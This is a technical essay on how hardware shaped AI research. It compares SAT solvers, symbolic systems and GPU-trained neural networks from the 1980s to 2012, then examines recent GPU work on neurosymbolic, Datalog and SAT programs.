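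Moving the old solvers from the old computer to the new one raised the average number of problems solved by 27. Replacing them with new solvers on the old computer raised it by 41. Doing both raised it by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. One reason may be that programmers design solvers for the computers of their day. MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Modern solvers also spend time simplifying the formula during the search, which suits processors that can carry out many instructions while waiting for memory.

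Solvers without clause learning gained much less from twenty years of faster hardware. Satz, from 1998, solved seven problems on the old computer and nine on the new one. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to represent different periods. Knuth's version of the basic method from the early 1960s solved six problems on the old computer and only four on the new one. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, it solved four on the old computer and 45 on the new one. Knuth's clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

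### Exact problems and everyday knowledge

SAT solvers improved so much because they needed no knowledge about the world. The formula contains everything relevant to the problem, and anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the clauses. With a faster processor or a better method, solvers can therefore handle more problems without new knowledge from a specialist. Researchers could also measure their progress on shared tests. They held a first competition in 1992, and the file format that two of them proposed in 1993 is still the standard. Shared tests had a similar effect on speech recognition, but there they mainly helped statistical methods, while SAT solvers are symbolic.

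XCON's task was nearly as exact, since a part either fits in a cabinet or doesn't, but the facts about Digital's products changed constantly and people had to keep rewriting the rules by hand. Cyc had to cover all of everyday life, where nobody could list the relevant facts or say when the list was complete. This difference helps explain why XCON succeeded commercially while Cyc did not reach its goal. Symbolic methods did well where someone could specify the problem exactly, and stalled where people had to write down knowledge of the everyday world. Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step, fit this pattern. So does chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though with help from chips designed for the game.

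A few famous cases can't establish a general rule, and the way they became famous probably makes symbolic AI look less successful than it was. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program worked, they stopped calling it artificial intelligence. Histories of AI often leave out SAT solvers and configuration software, which work, while nearly all of them include Cyc. Most expert systems of the 1980s were much smaller than XCON and left few records of what their owners spent or saved.

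No purely symbolic project has had a budget like those of today's neural networks. The $200 million that Cyc cost over several decades would pay for about 3% of the hardware in Colossus, the xAI system that Pilz and colleagues describe. It is uncertain what a symbolic project could do with that much computing power. Cyc would probably have spent a larger budget on more people, since $200 million is only $100,000 for each of its 2,000 person-years, which leaves little for anything but salaries.

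## Experiments that trained neural networks on GPUs

More computing power would have done little for Cyc, whose main expense was people, but neural networks could nearly always use it. Until the mid-2000s, researchers mostly ran them on the same computers as other software. Some used Lisp machines, although by Zhang and colleagues' figures a Symbolics 3600 ran neural networks only about a seventh as fast as a Sun 3 workstation. Carnegie Mellon had a much faster machine called Warp, a row of ten processors in which each did part of a calculation and passed its results to its neighbour. In 1988 a group there reported running a network on Warp at 17 million connections per second, 68 times as fast as on the Sun 3, but few laboratories had a Warp.

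The Lisp language was less of an obstacle than Lisp machines. In 1987 Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun began writing SN, a neural network simulator that users programmed in a dialect of Lisp, and in 2002 they released its successor as Lush. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories used SN to develop convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. By 1998 one of these networks was part of a commercial system that read several million bank cheques a day, years before anyone trained a network on a GPU. Hooker calls Lisp cumbersome for neural networks and credits Lush with improving the software available for them, without mentioning that Lush was a dialect of Lisp. Lush kept weights in ordinary arrays and could translate slow functions into C, so a program didn't have to follow a pointer to reach each weight.

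### Neural networks drawn as pictures

The first experimenters had to express their networks as drawing operations, because graphics chips could only draw. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored the inputs in one image and the weights in another, then had the chip draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, a small program called a pixel shader multiplied a row of weights by a column of inputs and added up the products. The colours of the finished image were the result of the matrix multiplication.

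Their network classified the middle pixel of an 11-by-11-pixel window as text or not text. An ATI Radeon 9700 Pro ran it about 20 times as fast as a CPU they did not name. Preparing the images took 88% of the GPU's time, and the arithmetic alone was almost 200 times as fast. But the network was small and already trained, so the experiment did not test training on a GPU.

A year later Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Pixel shaders could not read each other's results, so even adding up a row of products took several rounds of drawing. With 1,000 hidden units (those between the input and the output), an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the group's own program on a 3 GHz Pentium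 4. Intel's mathematical library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which left the GPU only 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium. With 200 hidden units, the Pentium was faster.

An ATI card was more than twice as fast as the Nvidia one, but it stored numbers in 24 bits instead of 32. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and many of these changes were too small for the card to record, so the finished network made about twice as many mistakes.

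Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, found a similarly small advantage for GPUs. They rearranged the calculations of a convolutional network so that each layer became one matrix multiplication. With a tuned library, this made the program run 2.4 to 3 times as fast on a CPU. A GPU was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU program, or roughly a third faster than the improved one.

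### CUDA

*Implementing NN on GPU* (Gauntt, 2010) describes an early neural network program that mixed calls to DirectX, Microsoft's graphics software, with hand-tuned instructions for particular chips. Few neural network researchers knew how to write such code. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let researchers write an ordinary function in a language close to C and run it on the GPU in thousands of threads. Threads could also wait for each other and exchange results through a small, fast memory on the chip, so adding up a row of products no longer took several rounds of drawing. Nvidia also supplied a library for matrix multiplication. Ian Buck, who had worked on the 2005 experiment, joined Nvidia and led CUDA's development.

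Jang, Park and Jung returned to text detection in *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008). Preparing the data on the CPU still slowed their GPU program, and they made it about four times faster by dividing that work among several CPU cores.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) wanted to train deep belief networks with 100 million weights, when published ones had fewer than 4 million. These networks learn one layer at a time from unlabeled examples. The researchers kept the weights in the GPU's own memory, sent the training images over in large batches, and used tuned matrix libraries on both the GPU and the CPU. On a layer with 0.6 million weights, an Nvidia GTX 280 was 13 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. With 45 million weights it was 73 times as fast, and processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead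 of 35 hours.

Raina and colleagues attributed the GPU's growing lead to its ability to keep computing during memory delays when the matrices are large. Their timings suggest that a slowdown on the CPU mattered more. From the layer with 4 million weights to the one with 45 million, an 11-fold increase, the GPU's time grew 9-fold and the CPU's grew 42-fold. If the CPU's time had grown only in proportion to the number of weights, the GPU would have been 19 times as fast as the CPU on the larger layer. Each example takes about ten operations per weight, so on that layer the CPU did only 3.6 billion operations per second, probably about 7% of what its two cores could do.

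Also in 2009, Scherer and Behnke reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that CUDA made training convolutional networks about 100 times faster.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used a GPU to test whether the older methods had needed improving. They trained plain networks with up to nine hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation, the 1980s method, one digit at a time. Before each pass they rotated, stretched and warped all the training digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39 errors, set by a more complicated method. Training took almost five days on a GTX 280, which they said was 40 times as fast as a CPU, but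 they did not describe the CPU program.

The most famous experiment in the series had no CPU baseline. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

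| Experiment | GPU | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | 20 (running only) |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Pentium 4 with Intel's library | Up to 1.5 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | – | CPU with tuned library | About 1.3 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GTX 280 | Dual-core CPU with tuned library | 13 to 73 |
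| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | CPU, program not described | 40 |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Two GTX 580s | – | – |

### Intel's timings

Lee, Kim and ten other Intel researchers (2010) thought such figures came mostly from bad CPU programs. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, they tuned programs for both kinds of chip and timed 14 common calculations on a GTX 280, the GPU used in the 2009 and 2010 experiments above, and on Intel's four-core Core i7-960. On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. It was slower than the CPU at sorting and at one physics calculation, and more than ten times as fast only at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use special graphics circuits.

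They timed the main components of a neural network, but not a whole network. The GPU multiplied matrices at 364 billion operations per second, 3.9 times as fast as the CPU's 94 billion. For convolution, the operation convolutional networks are named after, the GPU was 2.8 times as fast.

Intel had an interest in this result. According to DV Hardware's *Intel*, Nvidia replied that the GTX 280 was its previous model and that Intel had probably run the GPU programs without tuning them. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) reports that Intel also helped fund a similarly sceptical study from Georgia Tech. The GTX 280's age matters little here because the neural network researchers had used the same model. As for tuning, Lee and colleagues used existing code to multiply matrices on the GPU, and it ran as fast as other researchers had reported. They also left out the time for moving data to the GPU,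 which favoured the GPU. A fourfold advantage for large matrix multiplications is believable for these two chips. The speed-ups of 40 times or more probably came from both a better chip and CPU programs that were far from optimal.

### Two months or four years

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long AlexNet would have taken to train on a CPU. Running the network on one photograph takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, and training on it takes about three times as many operations. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on each photograph about 90 times, for a total of roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication on a Core i7, training would have taken two months. At 3.6 billion operations per second, the CPU's speed on the largest layer in the 2009 experiment, it would have taken more than four years.

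A laboratory could have waited two months for one result, but researchers usually have to train many networks to find one that works well. Cireşan and colleagues trained five, which took 15 days on their GPU. With the CPU program, which ran at a fortieth of the speed, the same five would have taken 20 months. A better CPU program could have been much faster. They trained on one digit at a time, so the chip did little computation with each weight it fetched, and speed depended mainly on memory bandwidth. The GTX 280 had 4.4 times the bandwidth of the Core i7, so a well-written program on the Core i7 might have finished in a little over two months.

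Few laboratories had such programs or people who could write them. For researchers at the other laboratories, part of the GPU's practical advantage came from software, because Nvidia's matrix library gave them most of the chip's speed without much tuning. Someone could also have written such a library for CPUs.

### Google's 16,000 cores

A large company could train a very large network without GPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. They used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. Although none of the frames were labelled, one of the network's units could tell faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, when always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, and press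 coverage made the cat result well known.

Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment on three servers in a couple of days, and described it in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013; "COTS" stands for commodity off-the-shelf). Their network had 1.8 billion weights, and its best face unit scored 88.2%. Hooker cites the two experiments as a striking example of what GPUs could do, but says the second used two CPU cores and four GPUs. Each server had two quad-core processors and four GPUs, so the three together had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs.

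Twelve GPUs replaced 16,000 cores, or about 1,300 cores each, but the GPUs' speed explains only part of this. Coates and colleagues measured about 0.8 trillion operations per second on one of their GPUs, while Intel measured about 23 billion on a single core of the Core i7. One GPU was therefore about as fast as 34 such cores, and all 12 were about as fast as 400. Google's cores may have been slower than the Core i7's, but most of the difference must have come from how the two groups organised the work. A thousand machines have to keep sending each other weights and results, and wait while these arrive. Coates and colleagues connected their servers with a much faster network than usual. They calculated that copying the weights of even a moderately large model over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, compared with milliseconds for the GPU's calculations.

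They also changed the neural network to suit the GPU. In Google's version, each unit took input from its own small patch of the image, and their first GPU program for such a network reached only 300 billion operations per second. They then grouped the units into blocks, with all the units in a block taking input from the same patch. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the speed rose almost threefold.

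More computing power did not always improve results. When Coates and colleagues trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 servers, the unit that best detected faces scored 86.5% and the unit that best detected cats scored 69.4%, both lower than in the smaller network.

The Google experiment is strong evidence that neural networks of this size could be trained on CPUs. But Coates and colleagues were surely right that few researchers could get 1,000 machines, whereas a graduate student could buy two graphics cards for about $1,000. GPUs mainly made large networks affordable for small groups, such as the one at the University of Toronto that built AlexNet.

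### Photographs and training methods

AlexNet also needed ImageNet's photographs. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a small collection without learning anything that applies to new images. Researchers led by Fei-Fei Li had started publishing ImageNet in 2009, after paying people over the internet to label millions of pictures. MNIST has less than a twentieth as many images as AlexNet's training set, and its small grey digits are far simpler than photographs. But the other teams in the 2012 contest had the same photographs and did much worse, so the data cannot explain why AlexNet beat them.

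Some of the training methods produced large gains on unchanged hardware. Older networks passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Backpropagation uses the curve's slope to decide how to change the weights, so units on the flat parts learn very slowly. AlexNet used a function that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope never flattens for positive sums. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a smaller network with this function reached a given training error six times faster than one with a common S-shaped curve. That gain is larger than the fourfold advantage Intel's researchers measured for GPUs, but it comes from one small network, and the gain varies between networks.

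Another method, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It made AlexNet better at recognising new photographs but roughly doubled the number of training steps. A laboratory that could barely complete one training run would have had little reason to try it. The effects of data, methods and hardware therefore depended on each other. The large set of photographs made a large network useful, the GPUs made it practical to train, and dropout used some of the extra speed to reduce memorisation of the training photographs. Nobody seems to have separated these effects by testing each combination of old and new data, methods and chips, as Fichte and colleagues did for SAT solvers.

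### Hooker's argument

Hooker claims that unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks for decades. The argument has five main steps:

1. An idea succeeds only if several conditions hold at once, and suitable hardware and software are among them.
2. Researchers had most of the methods for deep networks by 1989, when LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation.
3. CPUs could not train networks with many layers, because matrix multiplication quickly used up their memory bandwidth.
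4. Better hardware was not available, since CPUs improved too fast for specialised chips to be worth the risk and neural networks had too few users to pay for their own.
5. GPUs solved the problem by accident, because manufacturers had designed them for games, and deeper networks then began to win.

The experiments support much of this. Cireşan and colleagues set a record with 1980s backpropagation, mainly by using bigger networks, more training and distorted images of digits. This is good evidence that some old methods had lacked only computing power. AlexNet is evidence on the other side, because it used dropout, which was new in 2012, and a simpler activation function that few people had used before. Accident also played a part. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually ended "in disaster" because of cost, obsolescence and poor software, and they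 chose graphics cards because manufacturers already sold them cheaply to everyone.

The claim about memory bandwidth is the weakest step. It applies to a program that fetches every number from memory each time it needs one, but a good matrix program works on blocks that fit in the cache. Each second, the Core i7 could do 102.4 billion operations and read 32 billion bytes, so it needed to do 3.2 operations per byte to reach full speed. Square blocks of 13 by 13 numbers are enough to reach that ratio, and they take up less than 1 kilobyte. In Intel's timings of matrix multiplication, the CPU reached 92% of its maximum arithmetic speed, and the GPU reached a smaller share of its own maximum.

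Memory bandwidth also doesn't explain why neural networks ran slowly in the 1980s. Zhang and colleagues give a Sun 3's speed as 250,000 connections per second. At 8 bytes per connection, it would have read about 2 megabytes per second. According to Patterson's figures, a memory module could already deliver 13 megabytes per second in 1980, so the Sun 3 was slow because it did so little arithmetic per second.

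Hooker's description does fit programs that train on one example at a time, as Cireşan and colleagues did. Such a program does only two operations for each weight it reads, so the Core i7 could reach at most 16% of its full speed. The description also fits carelessly written programs. Steinkraus and colleagues found that their own CPU program was slow at backpropagation because it read the weights in an order that made poor use of the cache. Intel's library read the weights in small blocks and doubled the speed of training.

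The argument is correct if it claims only that neural networks needed more arithmetic than affordable computers could do, but it then implies a shorter delay. If CPUs had improved at Thompson and Spanuth's rate of 48% a year, they would have made up a fourfold disadvantage in three and a half years. At the 8% a year Thompson and Spanuth give for 2008 to 2013, it would have taken 18 years. The real delay would probably have been in between, because matrix multiplication uses extra cores and wider arithmetic units better than most programs do. GPUs would also have improved during that time, so small groups without them would have stayed behind.

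### What Hooker says about symbolic AI

Hooker also argues that symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it suited the computers and languages of its time. This argument counts more against than for the idea that symbolic AI declined because its special machines did, though people sometimes cite it as support. If ordinary CPUs suited symbolic programs, researchers who replaced their Symbolics machines with Suns should have been able to continue their work, and the timings of Lisp programs suggest that they could.

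The dates also count against the argument, because symbolic methods lost their lead while nearly everyone still used CPUs, which Hooker says favoured those methods. The hardware lottery may help explain why neural networks arrived late, but not why symbolic AI was already declining when they did.

### Was it luck?

One objection to the hardware lottery is that methods succeed for reasons beyond their fit with the available hardware. A brain uses about 20 watts, has slow and sparsely connected cells, and learns from one experience at a time. A GPU can use 700 watts or more and works best on dense matrices and large batches. Yet brains and the neural networks trained on GPUs both appear to get their abilities from learning in large networks, often by prediction, and researchers have found similar internal representations in the two. On this view, hardware determines the form a good method takes,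 but some version of learning in a large network would have won on any sufficiently powerful machine.

The comparison with brains is a fair reason to think that neural networks did not win by luck alone. It is weaker evidence that nothing else could have won, because brains are the only successful design in nature, and people who build neural networks have borrowed ideas from them. The objection also doesn't refute Hooker's claim about timing, because even the right method may not succeed until suitable hardware becomes available decades later.

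Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues instead in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helps for a while, until general methods that can use more computing power overtake those programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If this is right, neural networks won because they kept improving as computers became cheaper, and GPUs were simply the cheapest computers available.

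On the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind accept that this may have made the lottery less important. If everyone uses the same kind of chip, ideas compete on more equal terms. But they also worry that the terms aren't really equal, because manufacturers design chips for the methods that already work best, which increases those methods' advantage and leads to chips that suit them even better. Nobody has shown that every part of intelligence reduces to matrix multiplication, and a method that needs something else may never get a fair test. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips built for large matrices.

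The 2005 experiment shows how this selection can start. Before choosing neural networks, Steinkraus and colleagues considered several other methods for the GPU, including decision trees, hidden Markov models and nearest-neighbour comparison, but ruled them all out because those methods read memory too often. Most of them were statistical, so the chip did not simply favour statistics over symbols. Sutton's essay does not divide the field that way either, since it names learning and search as the two general methods that keep improving with more computing power, and search was a central technique of symbolic AI. Steinkraus and colleagues had also ruled out search.

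## Measurements of symbolic programs on GPUs and new chips

Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out search for their 2005 GPU experiment because of how often search methods read memory. Researchers can now check such judgements with a profiler, a program that records how busy each part of a chip is. The most detailed profiles are of neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a symbolic program and often run both on one GPU.

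### Profiles of neurosymbolic systems

*REASON* (Wan and colleagues, January 2026) profiled six of these systems on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The best known is AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry problems. Its symbolic part deduces everything it can from the facts about a figure. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the symbolic part tries again. The table compares a matrix multiplication, typical of the systems' neural parts, with a logic routine, typical of their symbolic parts.

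| Measurement | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Computing rate, as a share of the maximum | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Arithmetic units in use | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Reads that found their data in the first-level cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| The same for the second-level cache | 73.4% | 32.7% |
| Memory bandwidth in use | 39.8% | 70.3% |
| Threads active in an average warp | 96.3% | 54.0% |

The logic routine missed the first-level cache nearly two-thirds of the time, and almost half the threads in its warps were idle, so scattered reads and warp divergence both slowed it down. But it also used 70% of the memory bandwidth, so it must have had many reads under way at once. A program that followed a single chain of pointers would use almost none of the bandwidth.

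AlphaGeometry's symbolic part took 63.8% of the running time but did only 19.3% of the arithmetic, so it took about seven times as long per operation as the neural part. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the inefficiency, because the count includes only floating-point operations, and a logic program spends much of its time on comparisons and look-ups. By Amdahl's law, AlphaGeometry would run 2.8 times as fast if its symbolic part took no time. In the other five systems, the symbolic part took between 35% and 64% of the time.

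*Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier profiled seven other systems on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card. The symbolic parts took 27% to 92% of the running time. The share was highest for NVSA, an IBM system for Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. NVSA needed 380 seconds for one task.

*CogSys* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that NVSA's symbolic part took 87% of the running time and did 19% of the arithmetic. This is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share several authors and their detailed measurements of NVSA's routines are identical. In both, moving data took about half of the total time, and most of that was spent copying it from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. Programmers could avoid some of that delay by keeping more of the data on the GPU.

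### What the profiles count as symbolic

Some of the "symbolic" parts in these studies have little in common with MYCIN. Ctrl-G, a system that fills gaps in text, relies on a hidden Markov model, the statistical method from speech recognition. NVSA represents each concept as a long list of numbers. It combines two concepts by circular convolution, which multiplies one list by every rotation of the other. If "red" were (1, 2, 0) and "circle" were (3, 1, 0), then "red circle" would be (3, 7, 2):

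$$
\begin{aligned}
1\times3 + 2\times0 + 0\times1 &= 3\\
1\times1 + 2\times3 + 0\times0 &= 7\\
1\times0 + 2\times1 + 0\times3 &= 2
\end{aligned}
$$

This calculation has no pointers to follow and no branches. It runs badly on a GPU when the program writes out every rotation of one list as a row in a table and multiplies the table by the other list. With lists of 1,024 numbers, the GPU has to read more than a million numbers and does only about two operations on each. Wan and colleagues propose a chip in *CogSys* that rotates a single copy of the list instead. It would move 3,072 numbers and do nearly 700 operations for each. A GPU program that kept both lists in fast on-chip memory could probably avoid most of the million reads too.

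NVSA is therefore poor evidence about Lisp-style programs. AlphaGeometry and LINC are better evidence. LINC translates English sentences into logic and passes them to a theorem prover, and its symbolic part took only 35% of its running time. All three studies also propose a new chip as the remedy, which creates a motive for finding that GPUs do badly.

### Joining tables by hand

A profile of an existing program can't show how well a redesigned one would run. The best evidence on redesigned programs comes from Datalog, a language for if-then rules much like those in the loan program. Programmers use it mainly to analyse other software, for instance to find which data each variable in a large program could refer to.

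Suppose a regulator knows which banks have lent to each other and wants to know which banks would suffer if another one failed. Two rules are enough:

1. If x lent to y, then x is exposed to y.
2. If x is exposed to z, and z lent to y, then x is exposed to y.

Bank A has lent to B, B to C and E, and C to D. A GPU engine can store these loans as two arrays, sorted by lender: the lenders are A, B, B, C and the borrowers are B, C, E, D. Rule 1 copies all four pairs into a table of exposures. Rule 2 then becomes what database programmers call a join. For each exposure, the program looks for loans whose lender is the second bank in the pair:

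| Exposure | Matching loans | New exposures |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | B to C, B to E | A to C, A to E |
| B to C | C to D | B to D |
| B to E | none | none |
| C to D | none | none |

No row depends on another, so each can have its own thread. The matching loans lie next to each other in the arrays, so a thread can read them in sequence. But where a thread should write its results depends on how many the earlier threads produce. Sun, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Worst-Case Optimal Datalog to GPUs*, solve this by doing the join twice. The first time, the threads only count their results, which gives 2, 1, 0 and 0. Adding up the counts of all earlier threads gives starting positions of 0, 2, 3 and 3. The second time, each thread writes its results from its starting position without waiting for the others.

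The next pass uses only the three new exposures, because the old ones would produce the same results again. It adds A's exposure to D. The pass after that adds nothing, so the program stops. The number of passes depends on the length of the longest chain of loans, so a table with millions of loans but short chains suits a GPU well.

### How much faster Datalog became

In *Optimizing Datalog for the GPU*, Sun, Shovon and colleagues (2023) present GPUlog as the first GPU Datalog engine to beat the best CPU engines. They compared GPUlog on an Nvidia H100 with Soufflé, a leading CPU engine, on 32 cores. GPUlog was 34 to 45 times as fast in analyses of the Apache web server, part of Linux and the PostgreSQL database.

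They give memory bandwidth as the main reason. The H100 can move up to 3.35 terabytes per second and the CPU about 0.19, a ratio of 18. That leaves roughly a factor of two to explain. Soufflé used the equivalent of only about 4.5 to 7 of its 32 cores. The group also tuned two of the engine's most time-consuming steps, sorting and merging, for both kinds of chip. In those tests an A100, the model before the H100, was mostly 10 to 20 times as fast as the CPU. The largest speed-ups for Datalog, like those for neural networks, are therefore partly due to CPU programs that used their chips poorly.

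The arrangement of the data also affected speed. *Column-Oriented Datalog on the GPU* (2025) describes an engine that stores each column of a table separately instead of keeping whole rows together. When computing chains of connections like the regulator's on five large graphs, it was 1.8 to 4.3 times as fast as a row-based GPU engine and 25 to 81 times as fast as Soufflé. Four of the five Soufflé times match those in the 2023 study, so they probably come from the same runs.

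The 2026 comparison is fairer, because Sun and colleagues chose a GPU and a 32-core CPU that each cost about $1 an hour to rent. Their engine, SRDatalog, beat three CPU engines on all 17 datasets. It was between 2.7 and 35 times as fast as the fastest CPU engine on each dataset, and typically about 11 times as fast. The gain was largest on a problem that took 24 passes and smallest on one that took 1,192 passes, most of which found only a handful of new facts and left much of the GPU idle.

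Earlier GPU engines could not run the most complicated of these analyses because they joined tables two at a time. Suppose the regulator wants loops in which x lent to y, y lent to z, and z lent back to x. If 1,000 banks have lent to one large bank, and it has lent to 1,000 others, joining the first two conditions produces a million paths from x to z, even if none of them closes a loop. Real rules can have six to eight conditions, and the intermediate tables filled the GPU's memory. SRDatalog assigns values to one variable at a time. It first discards every x that hasn't both lent and borrowed, which removes the first 1,000 banks.

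The large bank also gives the threads that handle it far more work than the rest. In an example in the paper, four items have 4, 9, 1 and 4 matches. With one item per group of threads, three groups would finish early and wait for the one with nine. SRDatalog lines up all 18 matches and gives each group up to five. This balancing, together with splitting the rule in two, cut the time for one rule from a Java analysis by a factor of nearly 36.

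Lobster, which Biberstein, Li and colleagues published in 2025, brings GPU Datalog to neurosymbolic systems. Each fact can carry extra information, such as a probability. If a network reads an applicant's income from a scanned payslip with 90% confidence, the rules' conclusion about the loan can reflect that uncertainty. According to Sun and colleagues, Lobster's developers reported that it was two to three times as fast as an earlier GPU engine. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, SRDatalog was 2.3 to 7.1 times as fast as the same engine, but they could not run Lobster because its code was not public.

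### Thousands of SAT searches

SAT solvers are harder to move to a GPU, because each step of a search depends on the last. Most attempts have tried to speed up unit propagation, the step that works out the consequences of each guess. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026) reviewed this work in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* and found no GPU version that had beaten the standard CPU method. Two groups had reported speed-ups of up to 15 and 6.7 times, but only over their own simplified CPU programs. Gupta and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison in 1988.

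Nadel's group chose a task that needs many searches instead of one. Before a company manufactures a chip, its engineers simulate the design on many random inputs that meet certain conditions. Each suitable input is a different solution to the same formula. The group's program, GPAP-S, can run on the order of 100,000 searches in one batch. Each search guesses a value, works out the consequences, and guesses again. If a search reaches a contradiction, the program discards the search, so it never has to trace causes or undo earlier steps.

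The program also stores clauses in an unusual way. Take the clause "no controller, or no tape drive, or a fan" from the computer order, and number its three alternatives 3, 5 and 8:

| Event | Alternatives left | Sum of their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 16 |
| The order includes a tape drive, so 5 fails | 2 | 11 |
| The order includes a controller, so 3 fails | 1 | 8 |

Only one alternative remains, and the sum is its number, so the order needs a fan. The program finds this out without searching through the clause. Both numbers fit into four bytes, and a single instruction updates them together, so the threads need no locks. For a formula with 32,000 clauses, each search needs 128 kilobytes for these numbers, which is how so many searches can fit on a GPU with 24 gigabytes.

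GPAP-S produced solutions 83 to 1,571 times as fast as CMSGen, a sampler that runs on CPUs, depending on the group of circuits and the conditions. If CMSGen used only one core, GPAP-S might be only 1.3 to 25 times as fast as 64 copies of CMSGen running on a 64-core server. That would still be an improvement on a task that chip companies care about.

### One search on two kinds of chip

A user who wants a single answer can divide the work between the chips. Kim, Portner and colleagues (2026), in *GaloisSAT*, start on the GPU with many random assignments and improve them with the gradient methods that train neural networks. They write each clause as a formula. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 1 for alternatives that hold and 0 for those that fail, then

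$$C = 1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)$$

is 1 when at least one alternative holds and 0 when none does. The GPU adjusts the variables to make as many clauses as possible equal 1. CPU threads then run ordinary solvers that start from the values the GPU was most confident about.

The method's competition score was 8.4 times better than the best existing solver's on problems that have a solution, but only 1.29 times better on problems without one. A good guess can lead quickly to a solution, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possibility. The score counts each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, so these figures aren't simple ratios of running times. Kim and colleagues had also sorted the problems beforehand by whether they had a solution, and used a different method for each group. Someone who didn't know the answer would have to divide the CPU threads between the two methods.

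*TurboSAT* (2025) reports a best-case speed-up of more than 200 times for a similar combination of GPU and CPU, again on problems that have a solution.

### Lisp on a GPU

An interpreter running one ordinary Lisp program would be slower on a GPU than on a CPU, because it follows one chain of pointers at a time. A GPU could run thousands of interpreters at once, but few people have thousands of separate Lisp programs to run, and the threads would constantly take different branches, which slows a GPU down.

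Garbage collection is more promising. The collector can start from many addresses at once and follow all the chains in parallel, much as PARKA spread its markers through a semantic network. The final sweep reads memory sequentially, which suits a GPU even better. *TurboSAT* mentions that the SAT solver ParaFROST already has a garbage collector that runs on the GPU. That collector presumably clears discarded clauses instead of Lisp cells, so it is only indirect evidence that GPU garbage collection would work for Lisp.

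GPUlog, SRDatalog and GPAP-S succeeded on GPUs because they have thousands of independent items to process, keep them in flat arrays, and rarely make neighbouring threads do different things. Their developers had to redesign the data structures and often the method too. Some symbolic methods can therefore run well on GPUs, but existing Lisp-style programs would not benefit without such changes.

### A chip for logic

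Wan and colleagues designed REASON, a small processor that would sit beside a GPU, for the symbolic work that doesn't fit this pattern. It would handle logic and probability calculations while the GPU runs the neural network. A compiler first turns a logical formula into a network of simple steps, removes redundant parts, and rearranges the rest so that every step has two inputs. Removing the redundant parts reduced memory use by about 32% on average, and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point on the tests that measured it.

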